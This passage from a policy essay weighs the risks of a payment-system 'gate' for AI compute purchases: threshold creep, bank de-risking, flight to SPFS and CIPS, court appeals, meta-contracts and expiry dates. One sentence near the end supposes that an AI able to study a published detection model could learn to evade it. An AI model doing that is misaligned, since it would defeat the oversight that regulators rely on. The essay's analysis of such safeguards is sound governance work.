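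In 2025 President Trump signed an order against banks that close accounts because of a customer's politics or religion. His administration has also relied heavily on banks' reports to pursue its own priorities, according to American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight*. In two Minnesota counties, banks and money-transfer companies must report transfers of $3,000 or more to anyone outside the United States. The administration says this is a response to fraud, including a $300 million scandal over child nutrition funds, while critics see it as part of a campaign against immigrants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to extend what he calls the Minnesota model to "every corner of the country".

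Thresholds are easy to change. In 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, the Treasury lowered the level at which money-service businesses must report cash transactions from $10,000 to $200, a fiftyfold cut. The same cut would lower a gate's $1 million threshold to $20,000, and more than half of all Fedwire transfers in 2020 were larger than that. So a gate that at first covered only large purchases of computing power could come to cover most wire payments without any change to its software.

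Misuse can also happen without anyone giving a bad order. American Banker reports that banks in the targeted areas must choose between paying for extra checks and leaving those markets. If a gate made banks responsible for false attestations, they might similarly refuse small or foreign AI companies and keep the large developers they already know. That would protect the biggest buyers from competition.

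Russia built SPFS and China built CIPS partly to avoid depending on Western systems. A gate would give other countries a reason to join these systems, particularly if Washington ever used it in a trade dispute, and the gate could not delay payments that moved to them. Saravalle, though, thinks people worry too much about the dollar losing its dominance and too little about domestic threats, such as cuts to the agencies that enforce the rules and growing opposition from people who think the rules hurt the economy.

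### Courts, narrow rules and published rules

Supporters of a gate can reply, with some evidence, that courts would restrain it. Money-service businesses sued over the border order, and the administration later raised the threshold from $200 to $1,000. But that is still a tenth of the threshold before the order, and the businesses had to comply or go to court in the meantime. If a gate wrongly stopped a company's $50 million payment, the company would need a decision within days, so the law would have to provide a fast appeal.

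Congress could also fix the threshold by law, allow the gate to consider only purchases of computing equipment, and forbid any other use of the records. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, which set the procedure for changing a rule, could enforce part of this law. The settlement software would reject a new threshold unless, say, both the Federal Reserve and a court had signed it. This would make it much harder to change the threshold quietly, but it wouldn't stop a government that could pressure both signers.

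Limiting the law to computing equipment would also bring back the problem of attestations, because a narrower law would make the gate rely more on what buyers and sellers report.

Publishing the rules would let a company predict whether its payment will go through, and let outsiders check that everyone gets the same treatment. It would also help evaders, as the New York Fed's messages helped the thieves correct their orders in 2016. Publishing the rules for a hold or a cap does little harm, since neither depends on secrecy, but an AI that could study a model for detecting suspicious buyers could learn to avoid detection. Holds and caps are therefore the easiest to protect from abuse, but they are also the least selective, so they delay the most innocent payments.

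An expiry date that a president cannot extend alone might be the best protection, because legislators would have to vote again to keep the gate. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in November 1979 was supposed to be temporary, but presidents have renewed it every year since.
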